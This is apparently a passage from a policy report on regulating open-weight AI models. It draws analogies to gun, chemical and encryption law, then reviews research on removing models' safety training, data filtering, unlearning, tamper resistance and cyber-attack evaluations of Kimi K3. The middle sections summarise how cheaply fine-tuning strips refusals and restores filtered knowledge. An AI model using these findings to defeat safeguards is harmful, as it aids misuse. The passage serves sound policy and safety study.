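The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*, 2025). Justice Gorsuch wrote in his opinion that one product, the "Buy Build Shoot" kit, required "no more time, effort, expertise, or specialized tools to complete" than a starter gun (WHYY, *Supreme Court upholds Biden rule requiring serial numbers and background checks*). Someone who had never seen the kit had made a working pistol from it in 21 minutes with common tools. Kits that take more expertise or special tools may fall outside the rule, according to the Network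 for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, and the justices left sellers free to argue that the rule doesn't cover a particular kit.

Nearly all eight considerations would count against an open-weight model, since fine-tuning is quick and cheap. But in gun law, ease of conversion matters only if the item is already a weapon of some kind. The Court treated the kit as a weapon because its maker plainly meant it to become a gun. Steel pipe can also become part of a gun, but nobody needs a licence to sell it, and a general-purpose model is more like the pipe than the kit. The reasoning in *VanDerStok* would fit better with a model that was nearly ready to write malware and was published with instructions for the last stage of training.

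The ATF's rule does not ban the kits either. Sellers must get a federal licence, check buyers' backgrounds, keep records and put serial numbers on the parts. A developer could run similar checks on people who download its model, but the checks would be useless once any downloader reposted the file.

### California's ban on convertible pistols

AB 1127, a California law in force since 1 July 2026, goes further than the kit rule because it stops dealers from selling complete, working pistols that most owners never alter. It mainly affects pistols made by Glock and its imitators, in which a cross-shaped plate at the end of the trigger bar holds back the part that strikes the cartridge. A small device called a switch, fitted to the back of the pistol, pushes the plate out of the way each time the gun reloads, so the pistol keeps firing until the user releases the trigger. The Office of Assemblymember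 Gabriel (2026), the bill's author, cites a 2022 shooting near the state capitol in which someone used a converted pistol. Six people died and a dozen were wounded.

California had already banned the switches, but they are tiny and people can make them on 3D printers, so legislators turned to the pistol as well. The definition in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127* (2025) covers a semiautomatic pistol that has a cross-shaped ("cruciform") trigger bar and that someone can readily convert "by hand or with common household tools" by attaching a switch, with no further engineering. Dealers may still sell hammer-fired pistols and those whose trigger bar is shielded against the switch.

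The bill also specifies that a piece of polymer moulded into the rear of the frame does not make a pistol compliant, presumably because an owner can cut it away with a household tool. By the same standard of tamper resistance, a regulator might not count an AI model's trained refusals as a safeguard, because a few hours of fine-tuning could remove them.

According to NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, Glock announced design changes soon after the law passed but denied that the law was the reason. If the law did contribute, it worked as Gabriel's office had hoped, by pushing a manufacturer to redesign its guns.

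Gun-rights groups sued at once. They dropped their first case in April 2026 and continued the challenge in *Renna v. Bonta*, where the Firearms Policy Coalition (2026) and others asked in August for an order suspending the ban. The federal government also sued on the day the law took effect. The Justice Department (2026) argues that California cannot ban "the most popular type of handgun in America", and that the Second Amendment protects guns in common use for self-defence. On 9 July a federal judge refused to block the law immediately, because it was not clearly established that the government could use the statute it relied on against a state gun law, and because Californians could still acquire the pistols through various exceptions. Neither reason had much to do with convertibility. The government's later request for an injunction was still undecided on 28 November, according to Civil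 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of California*.

Other states have passed similar laws, and judges have ruled differently on them. Connecticut's law covers pistols with the same trigger bar that an owner can alter by hand or with a common household tool (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Prohibiting the Sale and Importation of Pistols*, 2026). Dwyer (2026) reported on 2 October, in *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'*, that a federal judge had temporarily blocked it. Three days later, in *Bathras v. Moore*, another federal judge refused to block Maryland's law. Even for guns, then, courts have not settled whether a state may ban a popular product because buyers can convert it.

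Of the laws in force, AB 1127 comes closest to banning a product because it can be modified for harm. Officials do not have to show that the manufacturer meant any harm, or estimate how many buyers will fit a switch. But the legislature named one design feature and one conversion, and manufacturers can still sell pistols without that feature. In an open model, the equivalent of the trigger bar is the weights, and a developer cannot publish an open model without them.

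If courts applied the Justice Department's argument from popularity to AI, widely used models would be the hardest to ban. A developer who released a model quickly and found many users before the legislature acted would then be safer from a ban than a cautious one.

### 3D printers

Unlike a pistol, a 3D printer is a general-purpose tool. It can make toys, spare parts and medical models, but also switches and the main parts of a gun. Seventeen states restrict or prohibit printed firearms, according to Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. In 2026 several also proposed rules for the printers themselves, and New York was the first to enact one, in its 2026 budget law.

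California's bill, AB 2047, would prohibit the sale of 3D printers without technology that detects and blocks gun designs. According to the California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 2047*, the state's justice department would publish performance standards, and manufacturers would have to submit a declaration for each model by March 2029. Disabling the blocking technology to make guns would be a crime. By June 2026, the bill had passed the Assembly by 58 votes to 19 and was before Senate committees. The bill allows for imperfect detection. According to 3D Printing Industry, a trade publication, the standards would have to account for both guns the software missed and harmless objects it blocked by mistake.

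Washington's proposal is stricter. A compliant printer would have to reject gun designs "with a high degree of reliability". It would also need blocking that "cannot be overridden or otherwise defeated by a user with significant technical skill", as quoted in Fabbaloo's *Washington Bill Would Require Weapon-Blocking Software in 3D Printers*. Selling any other printer could bring up to five years in prison and a $15,000 fine. Fabbaloo thought it more feasible to have a use rule, which would outlaw making and distributing the guns, and then catch the people who broke it.

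Supporters of controls on 3D printers make the same argument as people who want to restrict open models. They prefer to put the control in the machine because design files are easy to copy and alter, and an arrest after someone has made a gun may come too late. But gun parts are hard to detect because they have no essential shape. 3D Printing Industry reports that detection systems look for known files and common variants. These systems might miss a new design, or an old one cut into unfamiliar pieces, and might block a harmless tube or bracket.

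These proposals suggest that when legislators worry about a tool that is too useful to ban, they leave it on sale and require a filter. If a legislature applied this approach to AI models, the consequences would depend heavily on which state's wording it copied. California's would allow a developer to release an open model with reasonably good safeguards and would make it an offence to remove them for a criminal purpose. Washington's would come close to prohibiting open release, unless somebody found safeguards that a skilled user could not remove. A printer manufacturer can at least try to lock its software inside a chip, but the user of an open model has the whole file, including the safeguards.

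### Chemicals, and a purpose rule with lists

Many toxic chemicals need no conversion. Water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine in much the same form that killed soldiers at Ypres in 1915. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses this with a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a purpose the treaty permits and holds it in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack.

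Under the criterion, chlorine is lawful when a waterworks uses it to treat water, but it is a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a bomb. The criterion also applies to substances that nobody has yet invented. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet-designed nerve agents that was not then on any of the treaty's lists. The treaty still banned its use as a weapon, and member states added Novichoks to the lists the following year.

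The lists, called schedules, determine how closely governments and inspectors watch particular chemicals. Schedule 1 contains sarin, VX and other substances with few or no peaceful uses. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes but which can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. Chlorine is not on any schedule, but Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War gas that factories now make in large quantities for plastics. Companies can make it, but governments must declare to inspectors any site that produces more than 30 tonnes a year.

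So the treaty combines a purpose rule with something like a threshold rule, and its strictest controls apply to the chemicals with the fewest peaceful uses. Legislators could treat AI the same way, with few controls on general models and strict ones on models trained for tasks like designing viruses. They would have to keep the list of strictly controlled models current, and the Novichok case shows why they should also have a general rule to cover models the list misses.

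The general purpose criterion would be harder to enforce for models than for chemicals, because inspectors infer intentions partly from quantities. They would ask why a country without an ink or dye industry had fifty tonnes of thiodiglycol. But a researcher and an attacker each need only one copy of a model's weights, and the two copies look the same.

### Encryption, and whether weights are speech

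Opponents of AI restrictions cite encryption most confidently, because the US government spent years trying to restrict it and then largely gave up. In the early 1990s the State Department listed strong encryption software as a munition. Exporters needed a licence, and putting the software on the internet could count as exporting it. Officials readily approved mass-market products with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, because intelligence agencies could search that many. A 128-bit key allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days on borrowed computers, so foreign customers who bought the approved products had protection that a determined amateur could defeat.

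Federal prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for about three years after his encryption program PGP spread abroad. They dropped the case in 1996 without charging him, and by then people all over the world had copies of the program.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the human-readable text of a program. Officials told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him two to one in *Bernstein v. United States*. The judges reasoned that cryptographers share ideas in source code, much as mathematicians do in equations. The licensing system was therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. It was unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced no firm deadline, and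 courts could not adequately review their decisions.

The case is weak authority for the claim that code is speech, though people often cite it for that. The court limited its ruling to source code, and later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules for publicly available source code, and the rehearing never took place. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Universal v. Corley* (2001) a third appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech but held that the government could regulate what the program did when someone ran it.

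Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. Nobody can read 70 billion numbers and learn an idea, and no person chose any of the numbers individually. Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. But researchers publish weights partly so that others can study them, and people use models to write and to get information. A ban based on what a model could tell its users would also look more like censorship than a ban on a machine does.

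Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court described the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed period, go to court promptly to defend a refusal, and bear the burden of proof. Courts have since required fewer protections for permits that don't depend on content, such as those for events in parks.

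These requirements would matter most for a rule that makes developers prove a model is safe, as Özcan and colleagues propose. If weights are speech and *Freedman* applies, the government would instead have to prove that the model is dangerous. The modifiability rule would face a more basic problem, because banning every capable open model would burden a great deal of speech. Even under the standard the court used in *Corley*, the government may not burden substantially more speech than its purpose requires. These limits come from American law, however, and would not protect a developer in Beijing or Brussels.

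### Conversion, severity and what lawful users lose

| Tool | Effort needed for the harmful use | Harm feared | What lawful users would lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video recorder | None | Unpaid copying | Home taping | Court allowed its sale |
| Radio scanner | A minor alteration | Eavesdropping | Almost nothing | Congress banned alterable designs |
| Gun kit | 21 minutes for one kit | Untraceable guns | Anonymity and convenience | Licences and background checks |
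| Glock-type pistol | Attaching a small part | Automatic fire | One popular design | Dealer sales banned in California; litigation continues |
| 3D printer | Obtaining a file | Untraceable guns and switches | Some harmless prints | Blocking software required in New York |
| Chlorine | None | Mass poisoning | Clean water, among much else | Only hostile uses banned |
| Strong encryption | None | Hidden crime and espionage | Private communication and online commerce | US relaxed its controls |

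Ease of conversion does not by itself explain which tools the law allows to be sold. The recorder, chlorine and encryption remain on sale although they need no conversion to be used for harm, while the scanner, which did need conversion, does not. Ease does affect how lawmakers word a restriction once they have decided to have one. The word "readily" leaves out conversions that require an expert with a workshop, whom no rule about products would stop anyway.

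Severity is a poor guide too, since chlorine has killed far more people than radio scanners have. It seems to affect how much inconvenience legislators will impose on everyone else, which is why a country is allowed only a tonne of nerve agents and similar poisons but any amount of chlorine.

The best predictor of a ban is how much lawful users would lose. Scanner owners lost a band of frequencies they had no right to listen to, and Californians can buy a different pistol. Chlorine and strong encryption have no good substitutes. Seven cases, most of them American, are too few to prove a rule about legislatures, and the pistol laws may yet fail in court. But the cases count against both simple positions. Legislators sometimes ban a product because buyers could convert it, generally when they can remove the dangerous feature with only a modest loss to everyone else.

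What users would lose if open AI models were banned depends on what they could use instead. Someone who uses an open model for letters and homework could switch to a closed one and hardly notice. A hospital that must keep records on its own machines could not switch, and neither could Hugging Face's staff when commercial models refused to analyse an attack. A legislature might accept those losses to prevent a pandemic but not to prevent some additional malware. It would not have to accept them if developers could do what the makers of scanners and pistols did and sell a version that buyers could not convert with ordinary tools.

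## Experiments on removing and protecting a model's safeguards

AI researchers have spent several years trying to build language models that stop working when users alter them, much as a manufacturer might try to design a tamper-proof radio scanner. Other researchers have tried to defeat these protections, and nobody has yet published a capable model whose safeguards a determined user can't remove. In the best-known experiment, training a chat model on ten examples, for less than $0.20, removed most of its refusals. Adding back knowledge that the developer left out takes more work, but it required less than $100 of computing in the two cases where researchers have calculated the cost.

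### How little it takes to remove refusals

In the ten-example experiment, from October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested two chat models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. Their paper, called *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, covered Meta's Llama-2-Chat, an open model, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo but sold a fine-tuning service. A customer uploaded examples, OpenAI trained a private copy of the model on them, and the customer used that copy through OpenAI's servers.

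The researchers first trained both models on ten openly harmful examples, and both then complied with most harmful requests. In a policy brief on the same work, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) add that the altered models would respond to requests for malware or bomb-making instructions, although the ten examples covered neither. They infer that the fine-tuning only removed the models' refusals, and that the models could then use what they had already learned.

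In a second test, the examples contained nothing harmful and moderation tools did not flag them, but they encouraged the model to do whatever the user asked. Between 10 and 100 of them were enough to weaken the model's refusals. Popular public datasets that developers use to make models more capable also weakened the refusals, but less.

This last result has no parallel among pistols and scanners. Cleaning a pistol doesn't turn it into an automatic weapon, but a company that fine-tunes a model for a school app might remove its safeguards without noticing. A law that punished everyone who weakened a model's safeguards would apply to that company. California's 3D-printer bill avoids this problem by making it a crime to disable the blocking software only when someone does so to make guns.

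Both models are now obsolete, and developers have since tried to make safety training harder to undo. They had made little progress by August 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Users could still defeat even tamper-resistant methods within minutes, using a few dozen examples.

Since the closed model's safeguards were as easy to remove as the open one's, Henderson and colleagues advised policymakers to focus more on how people use models and less on whether the weights are public. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, goes further and argues that restricting the release of weights would not fix the underlying weakness. Gomes also points out a gap in European rules, which place duties on people who modify a model only if the modification is significant. Removing refusals takes too little computation to meet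 any such threshold.

Henderson and colleagues are right that fine-tuning services share the weakness, but it doesn't follow that open and closed models are equally risky. OpenAI could inspect the examples a customer uploads, test the altered copy, monitor how the customer uses it and shut it down. The second test shows that inspecting the examples isn't enough, but OpenAI could still use the other measures, whereas Meta could use none of them once people had downloaded Llama. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that closed models may prove easier to protect in future, with some loss of privacy for customers.

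The modifiability rule, however, would not cover this case, because it applies only to releases and OpenAI never released GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights. If ease of modification is the reason for the rule, it is also a reason to regulate fine-tuning services.

### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

Developers usually build a chat model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns from a very large amount of text and acquires most of its knowledge. In the second, the developer trains it on a much smaller set of examples to answer politely, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. This second stage changes the model's responses far more than its knowledge, which helps explain why ten examples could undo so much of that training.

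Removing a model's refusals achieves little if the model was never trained on the relevant material, because its answers will be wrong or useless. Someone who wants good answers has to find suitable text and train the model on it long enough for it to learn the material, much as the developer would have done. How hard this is depends on how much the model has to learn and whether the text is available.

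A developer can also try to erase knowledge after pretraining, which researchers call unlearning. Most unlearning has turned out to work like a refusal, suppressing the knowledge without removing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called Circuit Breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of a dangerous topic. It suppressed the targeted biology knowledge well until the researchers fine-tuned the model on WikiText, a collection of unrelated encyclopedia articles. The knowledge then returned quickly, so it must still have been in the weights.

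A regulator assessing an open model can therefore disregard its refusals, and probably its unlearning. Gaps in the model's knowledge should get more weight, because anyone who wants to fill them has to supply material of their own.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

The main purpose of *Deep Ignorance* was to find out how much credit. The researchers, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models were identical except for what the researchers had removed from the training text:

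1. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on biology relevant to weapons. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total.
2. In the strictest version, they deleted every flagged document. In a milder one, a small classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples reread the flagged documents used late in training, and the researchers kept those it judged harmless.
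3. They trained every model on the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).
4. They tested the models on questions about harmless biology that stands in for the dangerous kind.

The fourth step needed care because always picking the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed the questions that other models could answer without reading them, and added a second format in which the model never saw the possible answers side by side.

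In that second format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall, and filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the missing biology over 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, while earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on WikiText, which had undone Circuit Breaking, did not restore the missing knowledge.

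Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, said in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious, calling 10,000 steps "not a very large amount" because anyone who can manage a hundred can manage several thousand more at little extra cost. A year later, other researchers estimated that an attack of this length takes nearly ten hours on one high-end processor and costs about $50.

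O'Brien and colleagues expected getting the text to be a bigger obstacle than getting the computing power. The biology questions and documents they used came from a larger collection that had cost over $200,000 to assemble, and someone who wanted real weapons knowledge would have to find or write material that experts try to keep out of circulation. They suggest this could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Nobody has measured the cost, and it would vary a great deal by subject, since university libraries hold good text on most of biology but good text on a secret laboratory technique may be almost impossible to get.

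Filtering has other limits:

- A filtered model can use information that someone hands it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Circuit Breaking helped here, but no combination of defences survived fine-tuning and supplied passages together.
- It suits knowledge better than behaviour. Other teams filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without knowing anything in particular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.
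- It removes harmless material as well. The keyword list caught many ordinary biology documents, and the researchers chose to delete too much rather than too little.

The seriousness of the first limit depends on who is using the model. A person who can find the right scientific paper could read it without the model, so the model may not add much. But experts find and interpret papers better than beginners do. Researchers have not yet tested on large models whether a model with a good grounding in biology would also make better use of papers than a filtered one.

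Filtering training data is harder for malware than for biology, because malware has so much in common with computer defense and ordinary programming. It is not yet known whether filtering can separate them. Filtering may never have been an option for the company whose programming model was modified by a stranger to write ransomware.

Many researchers still recommend filtering because they consider the alternatives worse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which deletes individual words and phrases where *Deep Ignorance* deletes whole documents, says that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information but safer than anything a developer can do after pretraining. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who listed research priorities after a conference in Singapore, say filtering is currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a released model.

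### The price of restoring knowledge to a protein model

The $50 estimate comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), which also reports its own test on a protein language model. This kind of model learns from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use it to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release such models with open weights and have preferred to safeguard them by filtering the training data. For several recent models, they excluded the genomes or proteins of many viruses.

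Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, both with viral proteins in the training data and with them filtered out. The larger filtered models were clearly worse than the unfiltered ones at tasks involving viral proteins and about as good at other tasks. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost ability.

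Restoring the largest model took between 12 and 20 hours on one processor and cost $47 to $79. At the same rates, the model with 650 million weights cost about $15 to restore, the one with 150 million about $1, and the two smallest less than 15 cents each. Maiwald and colleagues point out that if the trend continues, the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But it would have to rise a long way before it deterred an organised group. The estimates leave out the work of finding the data, which was easy here because nearly all of it is public.

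These tests measured how well a model handles viral proteins, and nobody has yet established how such scores relate to a person's ability to cause an outbreak. The results still weaken the argument that scarce data will protect filtered models, at least in fields where scientists publish their data openly. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data or to the models themselves. Controlling the data would leave most model releases unrestricted, but it would do little about sequences already in public databases.

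A virologist at a public laboratory who needs an ability the model lacks because of filtering can also restore it for $80, so filtering harms science less than it first appears. The low cost of restoration also makes filtering less effective as a protection.

### Training a model against tampering

A developer can try to set a model's weights so that harmful fine-tuning fails, rather than leaving harmful knowledge out of the model. Some methods simulate attacks during training and reward the model for staying safe after each one. Other methods add noise to the model's internal signals or remove some of its connections.

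Developers of these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In a March 2026 survey, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues found that when other people tested the defences, several hundred steps of fine-tuning overcame the best ones. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency.

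The gap probably comes partly from how people test defences. An attacker can vary the examples, the speed of training and the method of altering the weights, and a defence that holds against one attack often fails against another. Inventors try only a handful of attacks, so they can miss one that a determined opponent would eventually find. Any published figure for tamper resistance therefore covers only the attacks tried so far, and further attacks can lower it but not raise it.

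Another possible safeguard is to teach a model false information about a dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite biology papers to include errors, then added the results to the training text. This didn't improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. They suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

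The newest approach tries to suppress dangerous knowledge during pretraining. In *DETER*, published in November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute. They filtered out the most medical fifth of their training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that changed the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. To measure the effect, they counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to reach the level of a model trained on the unfiltered text.

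| Weights in the model | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2,090,000 | 20 times |

The last column is impressive, and the improvement with size is encouraging because the models that worry people are hundreds of times larger. But two million tokens is roughly the length of fifteen novels, or about 0.01% of the text Glarou and Jaggi used to train their largest model. Every model they protected reached the level of the unfiltered one. They conclude only that suppression makes an attacker do more fine-tuning, and they have not shown that the trend extends to larger models or to knowledge that is actually dangerous.

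### Modules that a developer can remove

A filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, so a developer who also wants a version for virologists must train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM that avoids the need for a second model. The work was a collaboration between the research company AE Studio and Anthropic.

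A language model consists of many layers, and GRAM changes one component in each. Alongside the usual large component, the core, it adds several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is then

core(*x*) + *m*₁ · module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ · module₂(*x*) + …

where *x* is the input and each *m* is 1 if the module is in use and 0 if it isn't. Training works as follows:

1. When the model reads ordinary text, the core learns from it. Now and then the developer also switches on a module at random, so that the core gets used to working with or without one.
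2. When the model reads text labelled as virology, the virology module is switched on and always learns from it. The core learns from it only part of the time.
3. After training, most of what is specific to virology sits in the virology module. Setting its *m* to 0, or deleting it, leaves a model that is good at everything else.

Roland and colleagues tried this on a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for private code. Removing a subject's module had about the same effect as filtering that subject out of the training data, and one training run replaced five. In further experiments with models of up to 5 billion weights, the results stayed close to those of filtering.

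Removing a module does not eliminate the model's ability in that module's topic. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, the researchers measured each model's skill at a topic as the share of full training needed to reach it. On stories about deadlines, the model scored 0.61 after the module for that topic was removed, and a model trained on filtered data scored 0.65. Predicting these stories mostly requires ordinary English, which the model's core has to learn anyway.

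Before an open release, the developer would have to delete the sensitive modules from the model file, because users could turn them back on if they were only switched off. A closed provider can keep every module and turn on the virology module for a vetted laboratory. An open developer that publishes one version for everyone benefits less from the method, because filtering the training data would produce much the same model.

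GRAM does have one advantage that would help both, which is that it handles missing labels better than filtering does. Nobody can label all the text on the internet correctly. When the researchers removed half the labels, filtering left much of the unwanted knowledge in place, scoring 0.85 on the same scale, while GRAM scored 0.60. Once a module has begun to specialise in a subject, it seems to absorb unlabelled text on that subject as well.

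Roland and colleagues tested tamper resistance only mildly, fine-tuning each reduced model on about half a million tokens of the missing subject, about 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used in *Deep Ignorance*. GRAM held up about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning. Roland and colleagues say an attacker with more text or computing power should expect to recover part of the removed knowledge. They also don't know how well the modules would work when a developer turns the model into a chatbot, and they warn that clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

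In July 2026, Anthropic cited this research as a promising way to make open models safer. On its page about the work by Roland and colleagues, AE Studio describes it as preliminary and says Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

### Measuring effort or the resulting capability

Casper and colleagues conclude that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. They believe developers can at most hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome, and are not sure that even this is possible. An attack that takes thousands of fine-tuning steps may still last only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

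If that is right, a regulator who applied the modifiability rule literally would have to ban every capable open model. Anyone who downloads a model can remove the refusals that guard its dangerous knowledge, or train it on dangerous knowledge it lacks. A developer who spent months filtering virology out of the training data would face the same ban as one who did nothing, and so would have no legal reason to filter.

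A regulator could distinguish between models by how much effort it takes to convert them to harmful use, as in the American rule on gun kits. By that standard, a filtered model is much better than one that merely refuses harmful requests. But every buyer of a gun kit has to do the work, whereas one skilled person can alter a model and put the copy online for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of copies with disabled safeguards already circulate online. An effort threshold would therefore have to be high enough to stop the most capable person willing to share an altered model, and $80 of computing is too little to do that.

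The other possibility, which a risk-threshold rule requires, is to measure what the model can do after someone has modified it. For a model that relies on refusals, testers would remove them first. For a filtered model, they would spend about as much on restoring the missing knowledge as a serious attacker might, then test how useful the result was. Filtering would count in the developer's favour only if the restored model was still of little use.

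Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues want developers to run such tests before every release of an open model. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running them.

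## How much a modified open model adds to an attacker's means

Testers can remove a model's refusals and retrain it to learn what the altered copy can do. These tests don't show whether the copy makes anyone more dangerous, because an attacker might get the same help from a search engine, an older open model or a closed one. Researchers have tried to measure how much help a model adds by comparing models on the same tests and by comparing beginners working with and without AI. The results for beginners range from no detectable help in finishing a long laboratory procedure to a fourfold gain in accuracy on biology problems at a computer.

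### Marginal risk in six steps

Much of the debate about marginal risk uses a framework from early 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, count only the risk of deliberate misuse that open models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. A language model that describes a dangerous virus accurately may sound alarming, but it adds little if Wikipedia describes the virus too. To assess a particular misuse, they propose six steps:

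1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six were incomplete. They say those six are not enough by themselves to show that open models had increased the risk to society, but they don't call the studies wrong.

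They also assessed the marginal risk of two other threats. They judged it low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could run them on their own systems first. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people. Someone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, people with no special skill could then run it on a laptop or phone, and there were already victims. Anyone could modify the open models in both cases, so a regulator who banned models for being modifiable would have treated the two threats alike.

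The framework doesn't settle whether to release a model, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It leaves out the benefits of release and can't cover threats nobody has thought of.

### Kimi K3 and an attack on a hospital

The 2024 conclusion about hacking needs revisiting, because models can now carry out attacks as well as look for flaws. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a good test case. Suppose a small criminal gang with modest skills has bought a stolen password for a hospital's network and wants to lock the hospital's files for ransom.

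The gang could manage some of this without K3. Metasploit, a free collection of attack tools intended for security testing, is much older than today's chatbots, and anyone can find instructions for it with a search engine. The gang could also have downloaded GLM-5.2 a month before K3 came out. A well-run hospital installs updates promptly, divides its network so that an intruder in one section can't easily reach the others, and keeps backups offline.

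Most of the evidence for the fourth step comes from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. One of its tests, which resembles the gang's task, starts the attacker with a foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American closed models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

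What K3 adds therefore depends on the comparison:

- **Web search and free tools.** The test included no people working without AI, so this has to be a judgement. K3 probably adds a lot for this gang, which would otherwise have to carry out the instructions itself.
- **The best earlier open model.** K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average, and sometimes finished.
- **Closed models.** K3 adds no ability. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the versions on public sale have them on. K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks. A gang that uses a private copy of K3 also has no provider watching, and the test could not measure how much that is worth.

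The same evaluation included ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the victim's machine, whereas the leading closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which tested a copy hosted by the testers, found K3 particularly effective at turning partial access into a complete chain of attacks, which is the help a gang with a stolen password needs.

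The hospital can respond by running K3 against its own network and fixing the holes it finds, if its staff have time. In the test, nobody was defending the simulated network, the attacker faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way through. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody directs it to and gives it access. For a hospital with a network like that, K3 seems to add a real risk beyond GLM-5.2. The test is much weaker evidence about the risk to a well-defended hospital.

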